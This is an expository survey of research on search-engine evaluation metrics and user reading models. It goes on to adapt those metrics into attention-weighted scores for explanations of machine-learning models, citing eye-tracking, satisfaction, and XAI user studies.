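If a metric is good, people should do better with a search engine that scores higher on it. The first attempts to confirm this failed, as Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008) describe in *The Good and the Bad System*. In 2000, Hersh and colleagues gave 24 people six tasks on two engines whose mean average precision (average precision averaged over queries) was 0.27 and 0.32. People didn't save significantly more relevant documents with the higher-scoring engine. A year later, Turpin and Hersh had 24 people look for the answers to six factual questions, using engines that scored 0.27 and 0.35. Again, people didn't answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring engine.

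Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, were not surprised that precision-based metrics had failed to predict success at tasks like these, and they tried simpler tasks. They built artificial result lists with mean average precision between 0.55 and 0.95, a much wider range, and had 30 people search on 50 topics. The better lists did not significantly shorten the time people took to find one relevant document, and only slightly raised the number of relevant documents they found in five minutes.

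Al-Maskari and colleagues used real engines and a sharper contrast. They took 56 topics from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which publishes search tasks along with official relevance judgements, and ran each topic on three engines. For each topic, they kept the engines with the highest and the lowest average precision. Fifty-six students then searched on eight topics each, four with the better engine and four with the worse, without knowing which was which. They wrote their own queries and had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could:

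| Average per topic | Worse engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes to save the first one | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries written | 4.09 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 2.04 | 2.34 |

All of these differences were significant. The better engine's average precision was four times the worse one's, whereas the engines in the 2000 and 2001 experiments differed by about 19% and 30%. To see whether those smaller gaps explained the earlier failures, Al-Maskari and colleagues sorted their topics by the size of the gap and compared the engines on groups of 14 topics. People saved significantly more documents with the better engine in every group except those with the smallest gaps. When the researchers measured the gap as a ratio, the engines' average precisions in the group without a significant difference were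 0.11 and 0.14, a gap of about 30%, the same as in 2001. But 14 topics is a small sample, and even in the groups with the smallest gaps people saved slightly more documents with the better engine, so the early experiments may have missed a small benefit.

Because of how Al-Maskari and colleagues chose their engines, the better one changed from topic to topic, so the study tested only whether average precision predicts success on a single topic. Researchers usually rank engines by an average over many topics, where the gaps between engines are much smaller. The official judgements also determined both the engines' average precision and which of the saved documents counted. When the researchers counted every document that people had saved, the better engine's advantage held over all 56 topics (5.31 documents against 3.96) but disappeared in the groups of 14.

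Turpin and Scholer's lists differed a great deal, so small gaps can't explain why they found so little. A more likely reason is that the metric didn't suit the task. Average precision takes every relevant document into account, while someone who needs one document can stop at the first. In the talk *The Psychophysics of Search*, Scholer (2012) described an experiment in which the metric matched the task. Participants had to imagine that their boss urgently needed a document on some topic, and their search ended when they saved one. The lists differed only in the first result, which was also the only result the metric scored. The median search took 90 seconds when the first result was irrelevant, 81 seconds when it was marginally relevant and 71 seconds when it was highly relevant.

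The data of Al-Maskari and colleagues fit this explanation. Precision over the top 10 results best predicted how soon people saved their first document, with a correlation of −0.43. Precision over the top 200 best predicted how many documents they saved, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.42 for average precision.

Searchers also disagree with official judges about what counts as relevant. Scholer classed 19 participants as generous because they accepted most of the documents that TREC's judges had rejected. A better first result saved them only about 3 seconds, versus 15 or 16 for those who shared TREC's standards or had stricter ones. The groups were small, and only the strict group's saving was clearly significant. But the pattern makes sense, because a generous searcher can finish the task with a result that the metric scores as worthless.

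People can also work around a bad engine. *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (2010) reports a strong relation between precision and performance on tasks that left people few ways to interact with the engine. It also found that people changed how they judged relevance with the precision of the results. When people have more freedom, they can try another query. The students in the 2008 study wrote about four queries per topic with the worse engine and about three with the better one. A metric that correctly describes how people read results may therefore fail to predict their success because they find ways around poor results.

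### Comparing the user model with what people do

A more direct way to check a user model is to watch people read. In *Users Versus Models*, Moffat and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 research students and staff at an Australian university as they searched on six tasks. Some tasks needed a single fact, such as the name of the deepest point in the ocean, while others needed more, such as the risks of several extreme sports. Participants had to mark each document as useful or not when they closed it.

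On average, people first looked at the results in order from the top, as most user models assume, but individuals skipped results and went back to earlier ones. People were especially likely to stop at rank 7, the last result on the screen, or at rank 10, the end of the page.

To estimate the continuation probability, the researchers took every look at a result and recorded whether another look followed on the same page. Suppose someone looks at results 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 4 and 2, and then leaves. Result 2 received three looks, and two of them led to another. Three looks are too few for a reliable estimate, so the researchers added one imaginary look that continued and one that did not:

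estimate for result 2 = (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.60

Averaged over people and queries, the estimated chance of continuing was about 0.75 at almost every rank. That seems to support rank-biased precision, which assumes the same chance at every rank. When the researchers fitted a single constant directly to the looks, however, they got 0.93. The imaginary looks probably account for much of the difference. In the example, six of the seven looks (86%) led to another, but the estimates for the four results are all between 0.60 and 0.75. Neither figure is quite the p of rank-biased precision, because going back to result 1 counts as continuing even though the person has moved up the list.

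Participants also varied widely around the average. The chance of continuing after a first result ranged from 0.57 for the least persistent participant to 0.99 for the most persistent. If those chances stayed constant, the least persistent participant would take 2.3 looks on average and the most persistent would take 100. With these chances as values of p, list B would be the better of the two lists about missed payments for the least persistent participant, and list A would be better for the most persistent.

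Moffat and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that uses several factors at once to predict the odds of continuing. Participants had estimated beforehand how many useful pages they would need for each type of task. Once they found that many, their odds of continuing were multiplied by 0.34. This would lower a 93% chance of continuing to 82%, and a 57% chance to 31%. Each step down the list raised the odds by 6%, and each extra query on the same task raised them by 10%. The type of task made no difference beyond its effect on how many pages people expected to need.

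A formula with more factors always fits the same data at least as well, so a fair comparison has to penalize complexity. The study used the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2 × number of fitted quantities − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood is higher when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually did. A lower AIC is better, so an extra factor is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. The size of a single AIC means nothing, but a model more than about 10 points behind the best one has essentially no support. The simple models in this table represent families of search metrics:

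| What the chance of continuing depends on | Points behind the best model |
|---|---|
| Person, target, relevance so far, rank and number of looks and queries | 0 |
| Share of the target found | 28 |
| Relevance of the current result, as in reciprocal rank | 37 |
| Nothing, as in rank-biased precision | 42 |
| Rank, as in discounted cumulative gain | 51 |

The rank model probably came last because it was penalized for using a separate number at each rank. Moffat and colleagues could not test average precision, because its user model depends on the relevance of documents that participants never opened. The comparison slightly favors the winning model, since the researchers picked its factors from a longer list using the same data. Even so, a lead of 37 points is large, and the finding that people stop sooner as they approach their target is easy to believe.

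This finding led to INST. An earlier version already modeled a user with a target, T, but the user's chance of continuing depended only on T and the rank. Moffat and colleagues made the metric adaptive by replacing one of the two Ts in its formula with the amount still to find. A regression on the same two factors, rank and the share of the target remaining, was 28 points behind the best model. The researchers left out differences between people because a general metric can hardly have a setting for every user.

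Laboratory studies are small, so researchers also use ordinary users' clicks to estimate how far they read. Wicaksono's doctoral thesis, *Modelling Search and Session Effectiveness* (2020), compared user models with laboratory data and with more than a million queries from Yandex, a Russian search engine. For searches without eye tracking, Wicaksono assumed that people had read everything down to their lowest click and perhaps a little further. Of the values of p that Wicaksono compared for rank-biased precision, 0.80 best fitted the laboratory data and 0.70 best matched people's attention on Yandex. These values imply that people read an average of 5 and 3.3 results respectively, so a metric tuned in the laboratory would give too much weight to results that Yandex's users rarely reach.

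People on Yandex adapted to what they found, reading an estimated 2.8 results when all ten were relevant and 4.4 when none was. Wicaksono compared six rules for how earlier results affect the chance that a user keeps reading. On one laboratory dataset, INST's rule, based on how much of the target remains, predicted behaviour best. A rule based on how quickly the user has been finding relevant material came last there but first on Yandex, where INST's came fourth. Even if a user model is right to include adaptation, its rule may be wrong for a particular group of searchers.

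### Whether the score matches satisfaction

In the 2022 paper that separated reading from valuing, Moffat and colleagues compared metric scores with satisfaction ratings for about 7,500 result pages. The people who had made the searches rated each page on a five-point scale.

The paper measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares pages two at a time. Tau is 1 if the metric always puts the more satisfying page first, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the metric always gets the order wrong. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.27 means the metric and the ratings agree on about 63% of pairs, and 0.44 means about 72%.

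For each user model, the researchers kept the way the user reads and changed what the user values. This table compares the usual metric with a version in which users value a page by the best result they saw:

| Reading as in | Usual metric | Best result seen |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reciprocal rank | 0.268 | 0.439 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.8 | 0.326 | 0.398 |
| Precision at 5 | 0.328 | 0.418 |
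| Discounted cumulative gain at 5 | 0.334 | 0.390 |
| INST | 0.335 | 0.365 |
| Average precision | 0.388 | 0.435 |

Valuing the best result improved the prediction for every way of reading. Expected reciprocal rank improved most, although its simulated users read exactly the same results as before. Someone who refines a metric only by studying how far people read could miss gains this large.

Wicaksono found something similar in searches with several queries. A formula in which people forget bad queries faster than good ones predicted satisfaction with the whole session better than one in which they forget all queries at the same rate. The improvement was small (a correlation of 0.80 against 0.77 on one dataset) and significant on only one of three datasets.

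In the 2022 table, average precision predicted satisfaction better than INST did, at 0.388 against 0.335, even though its user model is less realistic. Average precision assumes a user who knows about results they haven't seen, whereas INST was based on watching people search. People were rating the page, so a formula can predict their ratings without describing how they read. Moffat and colleagues also had to use an unusual version of average precision. They didn't know how many relevant documents existed beyond each page, so they counted only those on the page.

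The result does not replicate well on other data. Wicaksono tested both metrics on three laboratory datasets, using ordinary correlations, which are not comparable with tau. INST with a target of 2 correlated with satisfaction at 0.44, 0.29 and 0.36. Average precision correlated at 0.27, 0.06 and 0.19 when any partly relevant result counted as relevant, and at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.32 when only fully relevant results did. Counting only fully relevant results therefore raised average precision's correlations by at least 0.13, which left them just 0.03 or 0.04 below INST's. The 2022 study is not enough to conclude that an impossible user makes a better metric.

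How well a metric does also depends on the kind of search. On a set of Bing queries in which most people wanted a particular website, Wicaksono found that precision at rank 1 had a correlation of 0.15 with how often people left a query alone instead of rewording it, while precision over the top 10 had a correlation of −0.22. A page full of relevant results doesn't help someone who wants only one of them. On the other datasets, however, rewording was a poorer guide to satisfaction than some simple measures based on clicks.

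Developers usually want to know which of two search engines is better, and this was harder to predict. Moffat and colleagues used about 26,000 queries from Bing. Paid workers saw two result pages for each query side by side and moved a slider towards the one they preferred. Other workers judged the relevance of the top three results on each page. For each metric, the researchers compared the difference between the two pages' scores with the workers' preference. No metric had a correlation (tau) above 0.083, and valuing the best result did not help.

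Such a low figure is understandable because the difference between two scores contains the errors of both, and three judged results are weak evidence of a whole page's quality. Workers may also have preferred a page for its captions or the variety of its results, which these metrics don't measure. Preferences were clearer when the difference in scores was large. Even if the scores are only weakly related to preferences on each query, they could still identify the better engine over thousands of queries if the errors cancel out, but the experiment did not test this.

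The workers also seemed to value different things from the searchers in the first experiment. Metrics that add up all the relevant material matched the workers' preferences relatively well, while the searchers' ratings depended more on the best result. Moffat and colleagues suggest that the workers may have imagined that a page with more relevant results would serve more people. If so, onlookers' preferences may be a poor substitute for the opinions of people who needed the answer.

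### Whether realistic users predict satisfaction better

If more accurate user models also predicted satisfaction better, developers could tune their metrics with click logs, which they can collect by the million, and ask far fewer people for ratings. Wicaksono tested whether more accurate models do predict it better by varying the user's patience in rank-biased precision and the user's target in INST. Settings that brought the user model closer to people's behaviour generally also raised the metric's correlation with satisfaction.

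Raising p from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the squared error in the predicted continuation probabilities by at least 98% on two of the datasets. Despite this large improvement in fit, the correlation with satisfaction rose only modestly, from 0.41 to 0.44 on one and from 0.27 to 0.37 on the other.

The link between how accurately a metric models users and how well it predicts their satisfaction is looser when different metrics are compared. On the first of these datasets, discounted cumulative gain over five results had about 90 times the squared error of rank-biased precision at p = 0.8, because it models a user who always stops by the fifth result, and real people often continue. Yet the two metrics had almost the same correlation with satisfaction, at 0.441 and 0.435. Both give more weight to results near the top of the list, which may be enough to predict ratings about equally well.

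Wicaksono also computed scores with information that an offline metric would never have. One version weighted the results by how far down the page that particular person had read, as estimated from their clicks:

| Correlation with satisfaction | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five ordinary metrics | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Weighted by the person's own reading depth | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
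| Average relevance of the results the person clicked | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

These results only partly support the claim that a more accurate user model leads to better predictions of satisfaction, though Wicaksono takes them as further evidence for it. Knowing each person's reading depth, as far as clicks reveal it, added almost nothing to the best ordinary metrics. Knowing which results people opened improved predictions a good deal on the second dataset and a little on the third, but made them worse on the first. People also tend to open results that look good to them, so a click may already reflect part of the opinion that the metric is meant to predict.

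The evidence therefore favours a user model that is roughly right over one that is badly wrong, such as one that assumes people never look past the first result of a complicated search. It gives much less reason to expect that modelling reading depth more accurately will help. Researchers might do better to study what people value in the results they read.

### A procedure for other fields

Someone who builds a reader model for explanations could borrow most of this work:

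1. Write the model as probabilities that an experimenter can observe, such as the chance that a reader who has read one reason goes on to the next.
2. Give people a real task, and record at each item whether they went on and what they had found so far.
3. Fit several competing models, including one with a constant probability, and penalize each for its complexity.
4. Check whether the metric's scores predict how well people do the task. The task has to match what the metric assumes people want, and the experiment has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter.
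5. Repeat the test with other people and another interface before relying on the model there.

The fourth step needs a measure of success, and satisfaction is a poor substitute for one. In the 2008 study, the correlation between satisfaction and the number of relevant documents people saved was only 0.37. On the 14 topics where the two engines differed most, people saved 5.0 documents with the better engine and 3.2 with the worse, but were not significantly more satisfied. Satisfaction also depends on the task. In a set of 80 search sessions that Wicaksono reused, its correlation with task difficulty was −0.79. A loan reviewer's satisfaction with an explanation would be a form of approval, and would have all the same problems as evidence. Correctly predicting what the bank's model will do with a new file is a closer equivalent of finding the right document.

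A model of the average reader can also describe actual readers poorly. If the bank's reviewers differed as much as the 34 searchers did, some would stop after the second reason and others would read all six. A metric built on the average could then pick an explanation that suits few of them. Scoring each explanation separately for an impatient and a patient reader would at least show whether the choice depends on the reader's patience.

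The fifth step is needed because page layout strongly affects how people read. Participants in the eye-tracking study often stopped where the screen or the page ended. On a job-search site that Wicaksono studied, desktop browser users' continuation probabilities spiked at ranks 20 and 40, where one page of results ended and the next began. A model fitted to such data partly reflects the page length. People also read differently when pages mix in images and advertisements, and Trappolini and colleagues found that the usual user models fit language models poorly. A continuation probability measured on a written list of reasons might be just as wrong for a bar chart of the same reasons, where the reader can see all the bars at once.

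## Weighting an explanation by what readers attend to

A list of reasons resembles a page of search results, so we can adapt a search metric to score it. Search metrics add up the relevance of each result, weighted by the chance that a user reads that far. For an explanation, each feature's measured effect on the model's output can replace relevance. The score that follows is an illustration made for this text, and nobody has tested it on readers.

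### Building the score

Suppose a model's output depends on six features. A researcher ablates each one in turn, records how much the output changes, and divides each change by the total of all six. This gives every feature a share of the effect, e(i). If V(i) is the chance that a reader gets as far as item i, then

score = V(1) × e(1) + V(2) × e(2) + …

is the share of the effect that an average reader sees. Let the shares be 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and let readers have a 70% chance of going on after each item:

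| Position | Chance of reading this far | Largest first | Seen | Smallest first | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.06 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.074 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 0.40 | 0.067 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

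Both lists give the right number for every feature, so they are equally faithful. An ideal reader would see all of the effect in either, but the average reader sees 0.70 of it in one and 0.31 in the other. Order matters less for patient readers. If readers have a 90% chance of going on to the next feature, they see 0.88 and 0.68 of the effect on average.

The shares have to come from the ablation, not from the explanation itself. Otherwise, an explanation could score 1.00 by attributing the whole effect to its first item.

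Moffat and colleagues call this kind of sum an expected total gain. Many search metrics divide it by the average number of items read, to get a rate. Doing that here would be a mistake because it would reward leaving out true reasons. The list with the largest effect first would score 0.24, while a list that named only the top feature would score 0.40. The undivided total also discourages padding, at least at the top of the list. Putting a feature with no effect first pushes everything else down and cuts the score from 0.70 to 0.49.

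Listing effects from largest to smallest gives the best score however patient readers are. When two explanations both have the order wrong, readers' patience can determine which one scores higher. Suppose one list starts with the 0.40 feature and then runs from smallest to largest, while another starts with 0.25, 0.15 and 0.40 and then continues from largest to smallest. If readers have a 50% chance of going on to the next feature, the first list scores 0.46 and the second 0.44. If they have a 70% chance, the first scores 0.57 and the second 0.61.

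### Published scores that weight by position

The nearest published relative measures stability. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed a few words in a text, kept its meaning and the model's answer the same, and checked whether LIME's list of important words changed. One of the measures they used to compare the lists was rank-biased overlap:

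overlap = (1 − p) × [share of the top 1 in common + p × share of the top 2 in common + p² × share of the top 3 in common + …]

The weights are the same as in rank-biased precision. Burger and colleagues justify them by noting that many users care only about the top few features. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) had chosen the measure because it puts most of the weight on the top five features without ignoring the rest.

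In one example, the researchers changed "vomit" to "puked" and "lot" to "lots" in a patient's complaint of heartburn. With p at 0.5, the overlap between the explanations before and after the change was 0.75. Their similarity was 0.10 on a measure that treats all positions alike.

Burger and colleagues set p by hand, and their choice affects how unstable LIME appears. On short tweets, they counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity below 50%. The success rate was 40% with p at 0.5, 29% at 0.7 and 7% at 0.9. The measure also compares one explanation with another, so two lists can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the model.

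Research on recommender systems has a closer match in form. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) and *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (2026) rank short statements that could explain a recommendation. They score the ranking with normalized discounted cumulative gain, which is DCG divided by the highest value the list could have reached. A statement counts as relevant if it belongs to a reference set for that user and item, so the score measures agreement with that set and does not measure the statement's effect on the recommender.

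Software engineers used an attention-based score for a similar task years ago, and it did badly when researchers checked it against users. Some debugging tools rank the lines of a program by how likely they are to contain the fault. The usual score was the percentage of the program that a developer would inspect, going down the list, before reaching the faulty line. *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* summarizes a user study by Parnin and Orso in which the successful developers jumped around the list, and only those who failed to fix the fault went through it in order. People also gave up on the tool after a certain number of lines. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, by Parnin and Orso, also criticizes the assumption that developers understand a bug once they have seen the faulty line. A score for explanations could fail in the same ways.

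### What readers look at

Search researchers have estimated the probability that a reader continues from each result to the next. Nobody seems to have done this for a list of reasons, and the available evidence is less direct.

The most useful study for this purpose is *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which interviewed 20 undergraduates as they thought aloud while predicting a model's answers from five features. When the students saw attribution bars, they often looked only at the largest ones, and turned to the small ones when the bars for and against nearly cancelled out. If readers pick out the largest bars wherever they appear in the list, reversing it does little harm, and the gap between 0.70 and 0.31 mostly disappears. A study of 20 people and five features is too small to settle this, but it is a reason to question the example's figures for the reversed list.

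The students' habit is also sensible, which a simple attention score misses. In the bank's list of reasons for rejecting the loan applicant, the score starts at the reference value of 62, and the two largest bars lower it by 24 points to 38. The positive bars add at most 6 points, so the total must end up below the pass mark of 50. A reader who looks closely at just those two largest bars has covered 24 of the list's 43 points, or 56%, but can already predict the rejection. The applicant, who wants to know what to change, still needs the other bars. So the stopping rule and the value of what a reader has seen both depend on the reader's question.

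Eye tracking suggests that people don't turn to explanations when they most need them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports a simulation in which 19 intensive-care physicians made prescribing decisions before and after seeing an AI's advice, some of which was unsafe. The physicians looked significantly more at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but they didn't look significantly more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't correlate with how much they looked at them, so a questionnaire is a poor way to estimate V(i).

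*Unpacking Interpretability* (Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues, 2026) combined people's preferences with reaction times and gaze. The 73 participants compared two equally good ways of packing items into bins, not explanations of a model, and chose the one that was easier to understand. They preferred displays sorted by size, and each standard deviation of extra disorder lowered the odds of choosing a solution by 31%. They also preferred bins with simple contents and solutions close to what a simple rule would produce (fill the largest bin with the largest items first).

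These preferences hardly showed up in the other measures. Decisions were 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference in how closely the solutions followed the simple rule, and differences in order had no reliable effect on speed. An earlier round of the study had found faster decisions for all three properties, but two of those results didn't replicate. Webcam eye tracking found no relation between any of the properties and where people looked. It may have missed a real effect, because webcams are imprecise and Pegler and colleagues could only compare total gaze on the left and right halves of the screen. Still, the study's evidence for sorted displays is that people like them, and it gives no estimate of how much more people take in.

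Reading times vary too much between groups to fill the gap. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how long people spent on pages of explanation charts, with and without text written by a language model. Among 128 participants, the text raised the median from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, not a significant change. In a second group of 63, using the same materials and platform, it raised the median by 80% to 158%, depending on the page. An extra 1.3 seconds is hardly enough to read a written explanation, so many people in the first group may have skipped it. A continuation probability fitted to one group could be badly wrong for the other.

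Experimenters sometimes discourage skimming by controlling how people read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the text appeared one word at a time, and participants could answer only once it was complete. This is a reasonable way to study how an explanation affects people who read it, but it can't show how many would have read it otherwise.

Readers who attend to the explanation may also give less attention to the case itself. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, asked 30 people whether medical articles belonged to the topics that a classifier had assigned. Highlighted sentences and confidence values improved people's opinion of the system but not their accuracy. Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which people read the highlighted parts of a document and overlooked the rest.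 The attention score includes what readers gain from each reason but leaves out the information they miss elsewhere while reading it.

### Reasons that overlap

Relevance judgements usually treat search results as independent, and the basic score treats features the same way, but features interact. The bank's model takes off the same 24 points for high debt, a missed payment or both, so when an applicant has both, ablating either one alone changes nothing. The formula would give both a share of zero and count the main causes of the rejection as padding.

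Shapley values avoid that by splitting the 24 points evenly. People seem to find such splits natural when they understand the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, asked crowdworkers to divide credit in simple cases, such as a prize that depended on the best of three players' scores. Their answers matched Shapley values much more closely than they matched two other methods. But the loan reviewer went wrong in working backwards from the divided credit to the model, which is harder than dividing credit in a model you understand.

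A better repair is the aggregation function A(i) from the extended search framework of Moffat and colleagues, which values everything the reader has seen by the time they stop. The score is its average over readers who stop at different points. For an explanation, A(i) can be the joint effect of the first i features. The researcher can measure this by giving those features to the reference applicant or by removing them from the rejected one. Here are the scores for two orders of the bank's top three reasons, with a 70% chance of reading on and each value divided by the 33 points that all three take off together:

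| How A(i) is measured | Debt, missed payment, credit history | Debt, credit history, missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reasons to the reference applicant | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Removing them from the rejected applicant | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Summing their Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The better order depends on whether factors are added or removed, much as sufficiency and comprehensiveness gave different explanations the higher score. Adding factors suits a reviewer who wants to know what was enough to cause the rejection. The applicant is better served by removing them, because paying off the debt doesn't help unless the missed payment goes too. Summing the effects of the factors hides the choice between these two methods.

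### Reasons that readers get wrong

A searcher can misjudge a result, but search metrics mostly assume that reading it is enough. Readers of explanations often see an item and misunderstand it. The score can include this with q(i), the chance that someone who reads item i understands it correctly:

score = V(1) × q(1) × e(1) + V(2) × q(2) × e(2) + …

If q is 0.8 throughout, the score for the list that puts the largest effect first falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A constant q lowers every score by the same proportion and can't change a ranking, so q is worth measuring only where it differs between items or formats.

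In all three of their studies of shaded text, Schuff and colleagues found that a word's length affected how important readers rated it. In English reviews, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to the larger block of colour behind a longer word. People also rated emotional words as more important than the shading implied, probably because those words mattered to their own reading of the review. The shading itself still had by far the largest effect on ratings.

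A word's position in the sentence, the factor search metrics depend on most, affected the ratings only in the German study. But the experimenters pointed each participant to the word they had to rate, so the studies measure how people misread a word once they look at it. They provide little evidence about which words people would have noticed on their own.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, a study with 100 crowdworkers, that how readers misread a word's importance also depends on the words next to it. With random shading, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. When the shading came from real SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. A fixed correction for each word would not be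 enough, because q(i) depends on the whole display.

Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length but not most of the other distortions. Bar charts also have problems of their own. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) notes that SHAP plots draw long bars even when every feature contributes little. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) reports that SHAP and LIME plots in right-to-left languages can have misaligned labels and disconnected letters. The values in these plots are correct, but q may be close to zero.

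Treating a misread item as an unread one is too lenient. A reader who thinks a long credit history counted against the applicant is worse off than one who never read that line. Subtracting the misread effect instead of ignoring it would lower the 0.56 to 0.42. The right penalty depends on what the reader does with the false belief, so we can't set it using only data on how people read.

### Reasons that readers cannot check

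A reader of an explanation usually can't tell a true reason from a false one. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a model's written reasoning had influenced a later step, and compared their answers with the results of changing the text. People were right 29% of the time, while guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

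Adaptive search metrics let a user stop after finding something relevant, but a reader of an explanation stops when a reason looks satisfactory, whether or not it is true. The continuation probability must therefore depend on what the explanation displays, such as the size of the bar and how plausible the reason is, while e(i) still comes from the model.

Suppose an explanation lists an invented reason first, followed by the six true ones in the right order. The score is 0.49 if the invented reason is unconvincing and the usual 70% of readers continue past it, but 0.21 if it is so convincing that only 30% do. Reciprocal rank would instead assume that everyone continues past a worthless first item.

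False items can take up an expert's attention even when the expert can check them. In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on the video, and some of the marks are false alarms. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) found that the false alarms drew doctors' eyes for about a second, typically 18 times as long as the mark was on screen in recorded videos and 5 times as long in live procedures. The marks are alerts, not explanations, but the finding suggests that a false item can take more attention than its place in a list would imply. A score could allow for this by counting seconds instead of items, as time-biased gain does for search.

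### Explanations with no reading order

Many explanations have no set reading order. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) describes two standard SHAP charts that show the same values. One gives each feature its own bar, so a reader could work down from the top. The other joins all the features into a single horizontal bar, with red sections pushing one way and blue the other. A heat map over a photograph has even less order.

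People can take in some pictures almost at once. *SketchXplain* (2026) tested sketches and other visual explanations of a model that recognizes facial expressions. In a preliminary study with 80 people, showing the images for longer than a sixth of a second made no significant difference, so the main study showed them for no longer than that. When people see an image so briefly, it makes little sense to ask whether they looked at the eyebrows and then went on to the mouth.

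For displays like these, V(i) has to give way to n(i), the chance that a reader notices item i at all:

score = n(1) × e(1) + n(2) × e(2) + …

The arithmetic is the same for a picture as for a list, but the data are harder to collect. For a list, one continuation probability can give all six weights, and each reader's stopping point helps to estimate it. For a picture, each weight needs its own estimate, for instance by hiding the picture and asking people what it showed. Estimating each weight to within about 0.1 takes around 100 readers, and the results may not hold for another picture in which the same features have different sizes, colours or neighbours.

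## Simulating how readers reason with explanations

An attention score covers what people see in an explanation. The loan reviewer saw every number on the bank's list and still got the next decision wrong, so a fuller reader model must also cover how people use the numbers. In 2026, researchers at the National University of Singapore published two such models, CoAX and CoXAM. Each is a program that works through an explanation using steps the researchers took from interviews, then gives the answer a person following those steps would give.

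### From interviews to equations

CoAX began with the 20 undergraduates whom Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked to think aloud. The students predicted which of two labels a model had given to a case with five features, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some predictions came with no explanation. Others came with importance bars, which show how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, or with attribution bars, which show both. The students' methods depended on the display:

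- With no explanation, they picked a few features that seemed to separate the two labels, and compared each new case with earlier ones on those features.
- With importance bars, some recalled earlier cases with similar values on the features that had the longest bars. Others guessed each bar's direction from experience and added the bars up. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the feature values.
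- With attribution bars, everyone added up the bars for each label.

Some students found the explanation confusing and went back to ignoring it.

Most of these methods rely on remembered cases. CoAX gives each remembered case a weight S:

S = e^(A − α × d)

A = −0.5 × ln(t)

Here d is the distance between the new case and the remembered one, α is how close a match the reader requires, and t is the time since the reader saw the remembered case. The chance that the reader predicts a label is that label's share of the total weight. A memory loses half its weight each time its age quadruples, and CoAX drops it once A falls below a threshold.

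Suppose the loan reviewer remembers two files and α is 10. One is a rejection at a distance of 0.1, seen four minutes ago, and the other is an approval at a distance of 0.2, seen one minute ago. Their weights are 0.18 and 0.14, so the reviewer has a 58% chance of predicting another rejection. If the reviewer had seen the rejection 16 minutes ago, its weight would be 0.09 and the chance would fall to 40%.

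For readers who add up bars, CoAX uses a different formula:

chance of predicting approval = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ζ × total))

The setting ζ controls how decisively the reader responds to a given total. The bank's list adds up to −31 points, but the reference applicant started 12 points above the pass mark, so the total relative to the pass mark is −19. With ζ at 0.1, the reader has a 13% chance of predicting approval.

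### How well CoAX fits people's answers

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then recruited 335 people online and excluded another 165 who had failed questions about how to read the display. Participants studied 10 cases with feedback, predicted the model's labels for 18 cases with the explanation and 18 without it, and then did all of this again. For each block of 18 answers, the researchers fitted the strategies and kept the one that fitted best. They then simulated new participants with the same mix of strategies and settings. These are the percentages of correct predictions, with people first and CoAX second:

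| Condition | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution bars on screen | 86 / 79 | 95 / 96 | 84 / 81 |
| Importance bars on screen | 80 / 77 | 62 / 65 | 65 / 66 |
| Attribution bars in training only | 80 / 73 | 57 / 56 | 67 / 68 |
| Importance bars in training only | 74 / 69 | 59 / 58 | 69 / 69 |
| No explanation | 68 / 61 | 58 / 56 | 61 / 65 |

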